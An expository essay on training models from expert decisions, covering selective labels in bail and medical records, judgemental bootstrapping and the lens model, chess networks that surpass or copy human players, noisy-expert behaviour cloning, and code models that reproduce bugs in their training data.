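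The method relies on experts most heavily where no outcome can show that they were wrong, so it could reproduce their errors. Suppose emergency doctors almost never test patients who have no chest pain, including some at high risk. The method would label those patients as free of heart disease, and the model would learn the doctors' mistake as if a test had confirmed it. Similarly, if doctors always withdrew treatment from a certain kind of coma patient, the method would treat their agreement as proof that such patients never recover.

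### Accepting some cases in order to learn

A decision-maker can also obtain the missing outcomes by accepting some cases it would normally reject. Wei works out when this is worthwhile in the simple setting where applicants are indistinguishable. Each acceptance earns 1 − c if it succeeds and loses c if it fails, while a rejection earns nothing. If the success rate p is known, the best policy is to accept everyone when p is above c and no one when it is below.

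Suppose a lender has c = 0.8 and thinks a new group of borrowers is equally likely to repay 60 or 90 percent of the time. The expected repayment rate is 75 percent, so each loan loses 0.05 on average and a cautious lender would refuse them all. But 100 trial loans would lose an expected 5 units, and the lender would learn fairly reliably which rate is correct. If it is 90 percent, the next 1,000 loans will earn 100 units, so the trial has an expected benefit of 50 units.

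Wei proves that when future rewards count for less than present ones, the best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. If the lender cares only about its long-run average reward, it should always keep some chance of accepting applicants. Otherwise, early bad luck could make it reject a good group forever.

A bank can treat these losses as an expense, but if a court released dangerous defendants to improve its data, their victims would suffer the harm. A hospital can't withhold a test it believes a patient needs. Releasing more of the borderline defendants would be easier to justify, especially since Wei's calculation leaves out the harm to people who are rejected.

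### Preference pairs with missing outcomes

A developer could use bail records to train a language model that advises judges. Each file would be a context with two options, "release" and "jail", and the judge's decision would be the chosen one. Every case would give a complete preference pair, but training would not use the outcomes. For the 1,000 identical files, 800 pairs favour release and 200 favour jail, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If the reference model gave both options equal probability, then at the minimum of the DPO loss with β = 0.1 the trained model would favour release by 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one. It would advise releasing all the defendants who had threatened witnesses, because nothing in their files distinguishes them from the others.

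The developer might try to improve the pairs by reversing those that the outcomes show to be mistakes. Of the 800 released defendants, 80 offended, so their pairs now favour jail. But 80 of the 200 jailed defendants would not have offended, and no outcome reveals this, so their pairs stay as they are. The data now contain 720 pairs for release and 280 for jail, when complete information would give only 200 for jail. The correction reduces the number of wrong labels from 160 to 80, but all the remaining errors favour jail, which makes the data as a whole too harsh.

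Dropping the jailed defendants instead leaves 720 pairs for release and 80 for jail, which skews the data toward release. It leaves no pairs for files on which every judge chose jail, so the model's advice on those files would be extrapolation.

The reversed pairs would be a poor guide even if every outcome were known, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. Suppose 15 percent of a group of patients have a blocked artery, and doctors consider this risk high enough to test them all. If the developer marks "test" as rejected whenever a test finds nothing, 85 of every 100 pairs will count against testing, and an unnecessary test will count as much as a missed heart attack. The fitted score for testing will be log(0.15/0.85) ≈ −1.7 relative to not testing, and a model trained with a small β will almost never recommend a test.

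A developer can avoid this by estimating the risk first and then applying a separate threshold that reflects how harmful each kind of mistake is. The experts' estimates for coma patients would need a separate threshold too. An estimated 5 percent chance of recovery doesn't mean that 95 percent of pairs should favour withdrawing treatment, because a family may reasonably want to continue treatment for that chance.

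## Psychologists outperformed by statistical models of their own judgements

By 1970 psychologists had found that a simple formula fitted to an expert's judgements could be more accurate than the expert. They call the method judgemental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique called bootstrapping. A researcher records what an expert concluded from a set of facts, fits a formula that predicts those conclusions, and uses the formula in the expert's place. The researcher doesn't need to know whether the conclusions were right. The New York bail study found the same effect in judges, but the psychologists' work explains when to expect it.

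### Twenty-nine psychologists and 861 patients

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis and had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that gave a profile of 11 scores. The psychologists saw only the profiles and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They made these judgements for a study, so they were not observed decisions, but the comparison was fair because the psychologists and the formulas had exactly the same information.

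For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model, which multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then measured validity, the correlation between the ratings (or the model's predictions) and the diagnosis. The last column of the table converts each correlation into an estimate of how often the method would pick out the psychotic patient when given one psychotic and one neurotic patient. This conversion assumes that the ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

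| Source of the rating | Validity | Correct on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 66% |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 | 68% |
| Model of the 29 psychologists' average rating | 0.33 | 69% |
| Average rating of the 29 psychologists | 0.35 | 70% |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 | 73% |
| Formula based on the diagnoses | 0.44 | 76% |

The model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 cases. The largest gain was 0.07, and the largest loss was 0.01. The advantage also held on new patients. When Goldberg built the models from half the profiles and tested them on the other half, 86 percent still did better than their psychologists. When he built them from a tenth of the profiles, 72 percent did. Psychologists at the time believed that an MMPI profile had to be read as a pattern, so they would have expected a formula that merely added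 up scores to be a poor substitute.

The diagnoses were also expert judgements, but they drew on more information than the profile. Goldberg marks only three of the seven patient groups as uncontaminated, presumably because the diagnoses in the others may have relied partly on the MMPI. In two of those three, the typical model did better than the typical psychologist. In the third and largest, with 181 patients, the typical psychologist did better, by 0.20 to 0.13.

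### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described a judgement and the truth as two separate functions of the same cues, the pieces of information available to the judge. Later psychologists turned this "lens model" into an equation, which Goldberg used in a version that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
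- Re is the correlation between the truth and the best linear prediction of it from the cues. It is low when the cues say little about the truth.
- Rs is the correlation between the judgements and the linear model fitted to them. It is low when the judge is inconsistent, or when the judge uses something that a weighted sum of the cues can't express.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two linear models. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the right proportions.
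- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the formula in the right direction.

The equation follows from scaling the truth and the judgements to a variance of 1 each and splitting both into a linear prediction and a remainder. The predictions have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1−Re²) and √(1−Rs²). Neither remainder correlates with any weighted sum of the cues, so r is the sum of two terms, the covariance between the predictions and the covariance between the remainders.

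Replacing the judge with the model removes the judge's remainder, so the second term becomes zero. It also makes the judge's policy perfectly consistent, so Rs becomes 1. The model's validity is therefore G·Re. The table shows three judges, all with Re = 0.7 and Rs = 0.8.

| Judge | G | C | Judge's validity | Model's validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good weights, little valid information beyond them | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
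| Poor weights | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Good weights and valid private information | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The model improves most on a judge who has good weights but applies them inconsistently, because most of what it discards is random error. If the judge's weights are poor, the model is still slightly more accurate than the judge, but it copies those weights and so remains inaccurate. A judge with valid private information does better than the model, which discards that information along with the random error. For a judge with G = 0.9, judge and model are equally accurate when C is about 0.29.

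For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Perfect consistency would add 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 ≈ 0.072 to validity, while discarding the part of the judgments that the model doesn't capture would subtract 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 ≈ 0.046. The model's net gain is therefore about 0.03.

The equation also explains why modelling the psychologists' average rating did not help. Averaging had already cancelled much of the random error and raised Rs to 0.89, so the model had little inconsistency left to remove. It also still discarded the valid part of what it could not reproduce. Averaging improved validity more than modelling did, but it requires every expert to judge every case. Goldberg found no relationship between a psychologist's Rs and validity, so consistency alone did not indicate accuracy.

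### Smaller gains for experts

In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) used the equation and evidence from earlier studies to conclude that bootstrapping slightly improves judgements under almost any realistic conditions. He argued that people could therefore apply it blindly where outcome data are missing. In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) cited three studies in which it improved companies' production decisions.

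*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. The published version (2008) covers 249. Across the 259 tasks, the judges' average validity was 0.55 and their models' was 0.64. But most of the judges were novices, often in laboratories. The models' average advantage was 0.11 over novices, 0.05 over people with some training and only 0.01 over experts. Experts also had the highest average C, at 0.17 compared with 0.03 for novices.

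Private information is a likely reason. In some tasks the researchers gave judges the value of each cue, and in others the judges had to identify or infer the cues themselves, as professionals usually do. C averaged 0.03 when the cues were given and 0.13 when they were not, and the models' advantage fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that the judges were using information left out of the models. Goldberg's psychologists had no such information, so his result is a poor guide to records in which the expert met the patient and the model has only the file.

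Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies in which judges received feedback, since professionals rarely get it. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. For a subset of the studies, correcting for measurement error and other flaws raised the overall estimate to 0.23, but this figure describes an idealised comparison rather than the improvement a clinic would see.

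When the difference in accuracy is small, technical choices can determine whether a model does better than the expert it imitates. In a 1976 study, Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers judged 74 percent of the firms correctly and their models 72 percent, and 77 percent of the officers did better than their own model. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72 percent of the models did better than their officers.

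### Random weights and equal weights

A model of an expert might do well because it captures the expert's skill, or because almost any sensible formula would do well. Dawes describes a test of these explanations in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). For each of five studies, he and his colleague Corrigan made 10,000 linear models with random weights, fixing only the direction of each cue so that better test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried weighting every cue equally. The last column shows results for models fitted to actual outcomes and tested on new cases.

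| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
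| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights did better than the models of the judges in all five studies. Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better in four of them, and clearly worse only in the laboratory task with ellipses. The experts were useful mostly because they knew which facts mattered and in which direction. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it.

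The faculty ratings come from a study of real admissions decisions. The psychology department at the University of Oregon rated 111 of the graduate students it had admitted between 1964 and 1967, from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). The admissions committee's earlier ratings of the same students had a correlation of only 0.19 with these later ratings. An equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48 with them.

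This comparison is weaker evidence against the committee than it looks. The committee's rating scale had changed from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 students to calculate the correlation for its ratings, and with so few the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.56. Rejected applicants also have no faculty ratings, which creates a selective labels problem. The committee had already turned away the people it rated lowest, so its ratings of the rest varied less, which probably lowered their correlation with later success.

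Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues usually give similar results. Suppose two uncorrelated cues, measured on the same scale, are equally important. A judge who gives one of them three times the weight of the other still has a G of 4/√20 ≈ 0.89, and a judge who ignores one cue has a G of 0.71. But a judge who gives them equal weight and counts one in the wrong direction has a G of 0, and a model of that judge is useless. A shared error about how much a cue matters therefore does limited harm in a linear model, but a shared error about its direction can make the model useless.

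In a 1972 study by Einhorn, expert pathologists noted specific features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, and according to Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, a model of the ratings predicted survival no better. Yet a formula fitted to survival times did predict survival from the features the pathologists had noted. They had recorded useful evidence but drawn the wrong conclusions from it, and a model trained on those conclusions reproduced their mistake.

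### Models fitted to outcomes

Goldberg recommended bootstrapping only where outcomes are unavailable. With enough outcomes, a developer can fit the weights to them directly, and G no longer depends on what the experts believe. On his data, this raised validity to 0.46, compared with 0.31 for the typical model of a psychologist. Dawes reports that linear models fitted to bankruptcy outcomes classified about 78 percent of new cases correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly classified 80 percent of Libby's firms.

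Outcome-based weights are unreliable when there are few outcomes. Dawes advises having 15 or 20 cases for each cue before choosing outcome-based weights over equal weights, and at Oregon equal weights did better. People may also reject an accurate formula because they notice its mistakes. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's diagnosis-based formula and gave it up because it made obvious errors, although neither Goldberg nor Dawes knew of any psychologist who had done better.

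### The lens model and language models

A language model trained on an expert's decisions differs from a linear model on both terms of the equation. It can learn patterns that a weighted sum misses, so it may keep some of the expert's valid remainder, though it still lacks the expert's private information. Experiments with chess have shown that neural networks can also outperform the people they imitate. But a language model may be less consistent than a linear model, because it may answer the same question differently when the wording changes or when someone asks it again.

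*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared how language models, psychologists and physicians decided whether people with neurodevelopmental disorders should receive disability support. The models granted support about as often as the physicians and less often than the psychologists. They scored much higher than the experts on a measure of intellectual humility, but their judgements were no more coherent. The comparison shows that the models resemble the experts but does not show that they learned the inconsistency from experts' records.

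Dawes's distinction between coding information and combining it may apply to language models too. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had language models judge responses overall and on 87 attributes, such as correctness and empathy. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, made the right overall choice 63.8 percent of the time. Using fitted weights to combine its judgements on six attributes raised this to 68.6 percent, while putting the same six attributes in its instructions raised it to 66.8 percent.

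The fitted weights also reversed direction between datasets. Longer responses tended to be preferred in one preference dataset and rejected in another. A judge that learned to favour length from the first dataset would wrongly favour it in the second, and this kind of error lowers G most.

With human judges, researchers must infer the use of cues from the judgements alone. Researchers can inspect a language model's internal states, so *Represented but misread* (2026) splits the judge's side of the lens in two. The first lens describes how the model encodes the cues in a text, and the second describes how it turns that encoding into an answer. A model can therefore encode the information needed for a correct judgement and still give a wrong one. In that case, training on more expert decisions might be less useful than correcting how the model uses what it already represents.

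Other researchers use experts as the standard. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) fits linear models to the decisions of organisations and of language models, then checks whether the two groups weight the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree. Goldfarb (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, reports that an automated judge of news calibrated on experts' reasoning scored 0.86 out of 1 against the experts' consensus on whether reporting was neutral. It also assessed the quality of sources better than uncalibrated models did. These measures show how closely a model follows experts, but not how valid its judgements are.

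## Chess models trained on weaker players' games

A neural network trained only to predict amateurs' chess moves can play better than any of the amateurs, much as linear models of psychologists diagnosed patients better than the psychologists did. Chess suits the study of this effect because programs such as Stockfish, which play far better than any human, can estimate how much each move changes a player's chance of winning. The website Lichess publishes its users' games, which contain billions of decisions by people trying to win, few of whom are professionals. The game records also leave out very little, since they show everything about the position that the player could see.

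Lichess gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a win. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that the average rating on the site was 1525 and that only 5 percent of players were below 1000.

### Better than every player in the data

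In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on Lichess games from 2023, limiting the players' ratings to at most 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks read each game as text and learned to predict the next character. Nobody gave them the rules, the board or the players' ratings.

After training, such a network gives every possible move y a probability p(y). A setting called the temperature, τ, determines how it chooses among them:

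chance of playing y = p(y)^(1/τ) / (sum of p(z)^(1/τ) over all moves z).

At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move with the probability it assigns to a player choosing that move. Lower temperatures favour the more probable moves, and near 0 the network almost always plays the most probable one.

At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. A player rated 1450 would expect to score about 93 percent against one rated 1000. These two networks surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, and the third network did not surpass its players at any temperature.

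To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took positions from 100 games that the first network had played against Stockfish's weakest level. They compared the moves the network would choose at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish | Chose the best move | Chose one of the five best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
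| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The chance of winning rose by an average of only about two percentage points per move. The temperature made little difference in most positions but raised the chance by more than five points in a few. A weak player may play sensibly for thirty moves and then lose the queen, so avoiding a few large mistakes can raise a rating a lot.

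Some of those mistakes may have come from the network rather than the players. An imperfectly trained network gives some probability to moves that no player would make, and a low temperature makes these moves less likely too. The difference between high and low temperatures therefore probably overstates how many of the players' errors the network removed. This doesn't affect the main result, which compares the network with the players.

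Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of variety in its data. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves of players rated up to 1500 varied less than those of players rated up to 1000. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player may not play like a 2000-rated player who does. Three datasets are too few to establish this. The other two networks also stopped at around 1500, so that may be the limit of what a network of this size can learn from the text of games.

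### Scattered mistakes and shared mistakes

Imitation alone can't make a model better than the best player it learns from, because at a temperature of 1, a network that matches its data perfectly is right only as often as the players are on average. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. They also prove that a model can surpass the best player at low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most probable move would also surpass that player.

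Suppose players find the right move in a certain position 40 percent of the time. In one version of the example, the other 60 percent of their moves are split evenly among three different mistakes. In the other, those moves are all the same mistake. The table shows how often a network that has learned these proportions plays the right move.

| Temperature | Three mistakes, 20% each | One mistake, 60% |
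|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Always choosing the most probable move gives the right move when the players' mistakes are scattered, because the right move is then the most common one. If the players share the same mistake, this procedure is always wrong, whereas the players themselves are right 40 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds favour the shared mistake by about 58 to 1, the same as for the physicians' 60–40 split with β = 0.1.

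The right move only has to be more common than any single mistake, so the players don't have to find it often. If only 10 percent of them find it and the rest split evenly over 18 mistakes, each mistake has 5 percent and the right move is still the most common choice.

A player's habits can cancel out too, if other players have different ones. Suppose two players each find the right move 40 percent of the time, but otherwise one moves a knight too early and the other pushes a pawn too far. At a low temperature, a network trained on either player alone would always repeat that player's mistake. In their combined games, the right move appears 40 percent of the time and each mistake 30 percent, so a network trained on both would always play the right move. It would learn a player's mistake only if most of the group shared the habit.

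Real games include positions where players make many different mistakes and positions where they tend to make the same one. Suppose that players choose the right move 40 percent of the time in every position. In 70 percent of positions their mistakes are spread over so many moves that the right move is still the most common, and in the other 30 percent all their mistakes are the same wrong move. A network that always plays the most probable move will be right in 70 percent of positions, far more often than any of the players. But it will always be wrong in the remaining 30 percent, where the players were right 40 percent of the time. A network can therefore do better than the players on average and still make their shared mistakes more often than they do.

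### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three ways a model can surpass its sources, each of which needs a different kind of variety in the data. They tested all three using invented facts about fictional people and places, so that the models could not have learned the answers beforehand. They trained a language model on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about these facts, including the experts' false beliefs.

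Zhang and colleagues' chess networks show skill denoising, which requires experts' errors to be independent so that no mistake becomes more common than the truth. In one experiment, 100 experts each knew a random 20 percent of the facts and held a false belief in place of each of the rest. At low temperatures, the model answered over 80 percent of questions correctly, because about 20 experts gave the right answer to a typical question while the other 80 mostly gave wrong answers that differed from one another. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 percent.

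Skill selection can work even when people who don't know a subject share the same misconception, but it requires experts to write more about what they know than about what they don't. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60 percent. If the lawyer wrote 80 percent of the legal text and the doctor 80 percent of the medical text, a model that reproduces their answers in proportion to how often they appear is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 percent of the time. This doesn't require a low temperature. If both wrote equally about both fields, the model would score 60 percent, the same as either of them.

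Abreu and colleagues used a parameter α to vary how strictly experts kept to their own subjects. An expert who is right about a share s of the facts in some area writes down each fact there with probability αs + (1 − α). With α = 1, experts write in proportion to their knowledge, and with α = 0 they write about everything equally. Accuracy rose with α, and models trained on the writing of enough experts came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts.

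Lowering α slightly below 1 can matter a lot when non-experts outnumber experts. Suppose 10 specialists are right about a subject 90 percent of the time, 90 other people are right 5 percent of the time, and anyone who is wrong repeats the same myth. With α = 1, the data contain on average about 8.3 correct statements of a given fact and 5.2 repetitions of the myth. With α = 0.8, the non-specialists write nearly five times as much. The data then contain about 9.4 correct statements and 21.4 repetitions of the myth, so a model at a low temperature will repeat the myth every time.

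Skill generalisation means answering a question that no single expert could. One expert may know only who composed an opera, and another only where that composer was born, so neither can say where the opera's composer was born. The model must be able to learn how such facts fit together, and its training data must include enough examples of these combinations. After training on 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert knew, the model correctly answered 34 percent of questions that combined two experts' knowledge, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised this to over 60 percent. The model then only had to recall two facts in turn, each known to some expert, which made the task one of skill selection.

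### How predictable human blunders are

Other researchers train on the same kind of games to reproduce human mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg presented the Maia models, nine networks that each learned from 12 million games between players of similar strength. The networks cover ratings from about 1100 to about 1900, and each predicts the move a player at its level will make. Their best accuracy was between 50.8 and 52.9 percent, depending on the level. Weakened versions of Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves, and the best version of Leela, another strong program, matched 46 percent.

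Each Maia network was best at predicting the moves of players near its own level. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto laboratory behind Maia, points out that weak players might instead have played good moves mixed with random blunders, which would have left no 1100-rated style for a network to learn. When a player made a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent could take it for free, Maia predicted that exact move more than a quarter of the time. Most positions offer 20 or more legal moves, so a random guess would be right at most about 5 percent of the time.

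Maia's prediction is the move to which it assigns the highest probability, so a network that played its predicted move would have repeated the human's blunder in over a quarter of these cases. In the rest, it would have played a different move, though not necessarily a good one. Imitation therefore preserves the errors that many players share but removes more scattered ones.

The Maia networks avoid some of the errors in their training games and reproduce others. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain that each version plays better than the players it was trained on. They compare the weakest version to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out, but note that it still makes many human-like blunders. Its Lichess profile has shown a rapid rating of 1510, about 400 points above the players it learned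 from.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, defined as losing at least 10 percentage points of winning chances. It was right 71.7 percent of the time on a test with equal numbers of blunders and other moves. For positions that many players had faced, another network predicted whether more than a tenth of those players had blundered, and was right 76.9 percent of the time. The second task may be easier because grouping players averages out some of the randomness in their choices.

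Predictions of human moves have since improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on 884,049 positions. The table includes Allie, which comes from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020), version nearest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
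| GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model | 53.7% |
| Allie (2024) | 55.7% |
| Allie, also calculating ahead | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

No model could reach 100 percent, because even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position, as *Maia-2* (2024) notes. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 43 percent is random and how much follows patterns that these models have yet to learn.

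Some errors that seem random have a cause that the models weren't given. The tests of Maia and Allie excluded moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because hurried players seemed to move almost at random. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept those moves and trained two nearly identical networks, only one of which was given the clock times. They then sampled moves from both at a temperature of 1 in positions where the human player had less than 5 percent of the starting time left.

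| Who chose the move | Blunders |
|---|---|
| Human players | 11.6% |
| Network that saw the clocks | 11.4% |
| Network without the clocks | 9.5% |
| Network that saw the clocks, told that there was plenty of time | 9.0% |

Without the players' clock times, the network learned an average of hurried and unhurried play, so it was slightly too weak when players had plenty of time and too strong when they were short of it. Giving the network the remaining time, which only the players had known, made it imitate people more faithfully, including their mistakes. As the last row shows, a developer who records the conditions under which experts err can ask the trained model to act as if those conditions were absent.

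### Copying a noisy expert through a long task

A chess network's temperature can be set separately for each move, but many tasks require a long chain of steps, where an early mistake affects the later ones. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies such tasks mathematically. Its expert takes the right kind of step with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes a step drawn from some distribution of errors. The learner observes only this noisy behaviour and tries to match what the expert would do without the errors.

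If the learner only has recordings, the number of recordings it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, roughly in proportion to (1 − η)^(−H), where η is the expert's error rate per step and H is the number of steps. The likely reason is that few long recordings are free of errors. If an expert errs on 5 percent of steps, about 60 percent of ten-step recordings are error-free, but only 0.6 percent of hundred-step recordings are. Most recordings of long tasks therefore end in situations a faultless expert would never have reached, and contain little about what to do in the situations that expert would reach. When the expert makes no errors, copying recordings is as good as any other method, and the amount of data need not grow with the length of the task.

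The alternative is to let the learner attempt the task and ask the expert at each step what to do next. The expert's answers are just as noisy, but an error in one answer no longer spoils the rest of the recording, because the learner chooses each step. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed then grows at most with the square of the task's length.

These results assume that the learner knows how often the expert errs and in what way. When it doesn't know, Sriraman and colleagues have a guarantee for experts who have one right action at each step. Let α be an upper limit on the error rate, and let ρ be the largest share of the errors that any single action receives. Their condition is

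α(1 + ρ) < 1.

The condition ensures that the right action is the most common, because the right action has a probability of at least 1 − α and each wrong action has a probability of at most αρ. In the chess example with three mistakes, α is 0.6 and ρ is 1/3, which gives 0.8, so the condition holds. When all the players make the same mistake, ρ is 1 and the result is 1.2, so the condition fails. Querying the expert therefore solves the problem of long tasks but not that of shared errors.

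In one experiment, a small model had to find the remainder when the sum of 31 numbers is divided by 7, writing out its intermediate steps. The expert was another model. Each piece of text it wrote had a 20 percent chance of being random, and after its first error everything it wrote was random. The learner learned nothing from copying the expert's recorded text, even after more than a million examples. A standard method of querying the expert also failed. The learner chose its steps at random, according to the probabilities it gave them, so its attempts soon contained an error, after which the expert's advice was useless. When the learner instead always took its most probable step, it reached perfect accuracy.

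A second experiment used school mathematics problems and a language model whose temperature was so high that it solved none of them. One version of the new method still learned to solve some, but copying and standard querying did not. In both experiments the expert was a program that could answer unlimited questions, whereas a human expert could not comment on every step of a million attempts.

A developer who can't consult the expert may be able to create comparisons from the recordings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, trained a program to copy a demonstrator, then made the copy act more and more randomly, assuming that each increase in randomness made its behaviour worse. They could then pair its attempts and label the less random one as preferred, without a human judge. A reward model trained on these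 pairs learned to distinguish competent behaviour from random behaviour, and programs trained on that reward surpassed the demonstrator at simulated robot tasks and video games.

Brown and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement is guaranteed if the demonstrator is far enough below the best possible performance, the learned reward is accurate enough and the program optimises it well enough. A consistent bad habit could make the learned reward inaccurate. The habit appears often in the faithful copy and less often as the copy becomes more random, so the reward model may assign it a positive score, as if it contributed to the demonstrator's competence. The lawyers' outdated citations would get a positive score for the same reason.

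### Which conditions professional records meet

Records of professional decisions probably meet the condition for denoising in many close calls, such as borderline papers and biopsies, where experts' judgements are often inconsistent. A model has to find the majority decision among similar cases rather than identical ones, as it does in chess, where most positions after the opening occur only once.

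The number of options also matters. A chess player can go wrong in many ways, and so can a translator choosing a term from 27 dictionary entries. A judge who must either release or jail a defendant can go wrong in only one, so judges who err on the same case all make the same wrong decision. With two options, ρ is 1 and the condition becomes α < 0.5, so a model that picks the majority decision will be right only if most of the experts were. The emergency doctors shared an error, giving too much weight to chest pain, and so did the radiologists, who left out enlarged hearts. A lower temperature would make a model trained on either group's decisions repeat that group's error more consistently.

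Skill selection looks more promising, because professions divide their work. Cardiologists write most cardiology notes, and a translation agency can send contracts to its legal translators. Records of real work may therefore come closer than open internet text to meeting the condition that people speak mostly about what they know. But staff on a night shift take whatever cases arrive, and those who produce the most records aren't always the most skilled. If junior doctors write most of a hospital's notes, a model will learn mainly from them unless the developer gives senior doctors' notes more weight.

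Generalisation may need more examples of specialists combining their knowledge than ordinary records contain. A meeting where a surgeon, an oncologist and a radiologist plan one patient's treatment would supply such examples if someone recorded how they reached the plan as well as the plan.

The theory of noisy experts matters least for single decisions, such as accepting a paper or setting bail, and most for long sequences, such as the clicks and keystrokes that Meta recorded. A recording of an employee completing a hundred-step task shows what to do after her mistakes but not after the model's. Corrections of a model's drafts come closer to the better method because the expert responds to something the model produced. They lose this advantage when the developer replaces the model and keeps the old corrections, as happened with Amazon's translations. Experts also usually correct a draft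 only after the model has finished it, so even new corrections don't show what the expert would have written next at the point where the model first went wrong.

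## Programmers' bugs and insecure code in training data

Programmers publish even more of their decisions than chess players do. Code models learn from websites such as GitHub, where people share their projects, and the code there contains bugs. A computer can check some of this code without another programmer's help by running it on an input and comparing the output with the right answer, which is impossible with a clinical note. These checks, called tests, give a model's developer a way to correct errors that doesn't depend on the programmers' own choices.

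### Early models repeated known bugs

OpenAI's Codex, the model behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, learned to predict the next piece of text in public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex wrote worse code when the code it had to continue contained subtle bugs, and that instructions to write correct code did not close the gap. Larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the gap was wider for them. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a better predictor also predicts more bugs after buggy code. Codex had learned to match the quality of the code it was given, much as the Maia networks learned to play like people with a given chess rating.

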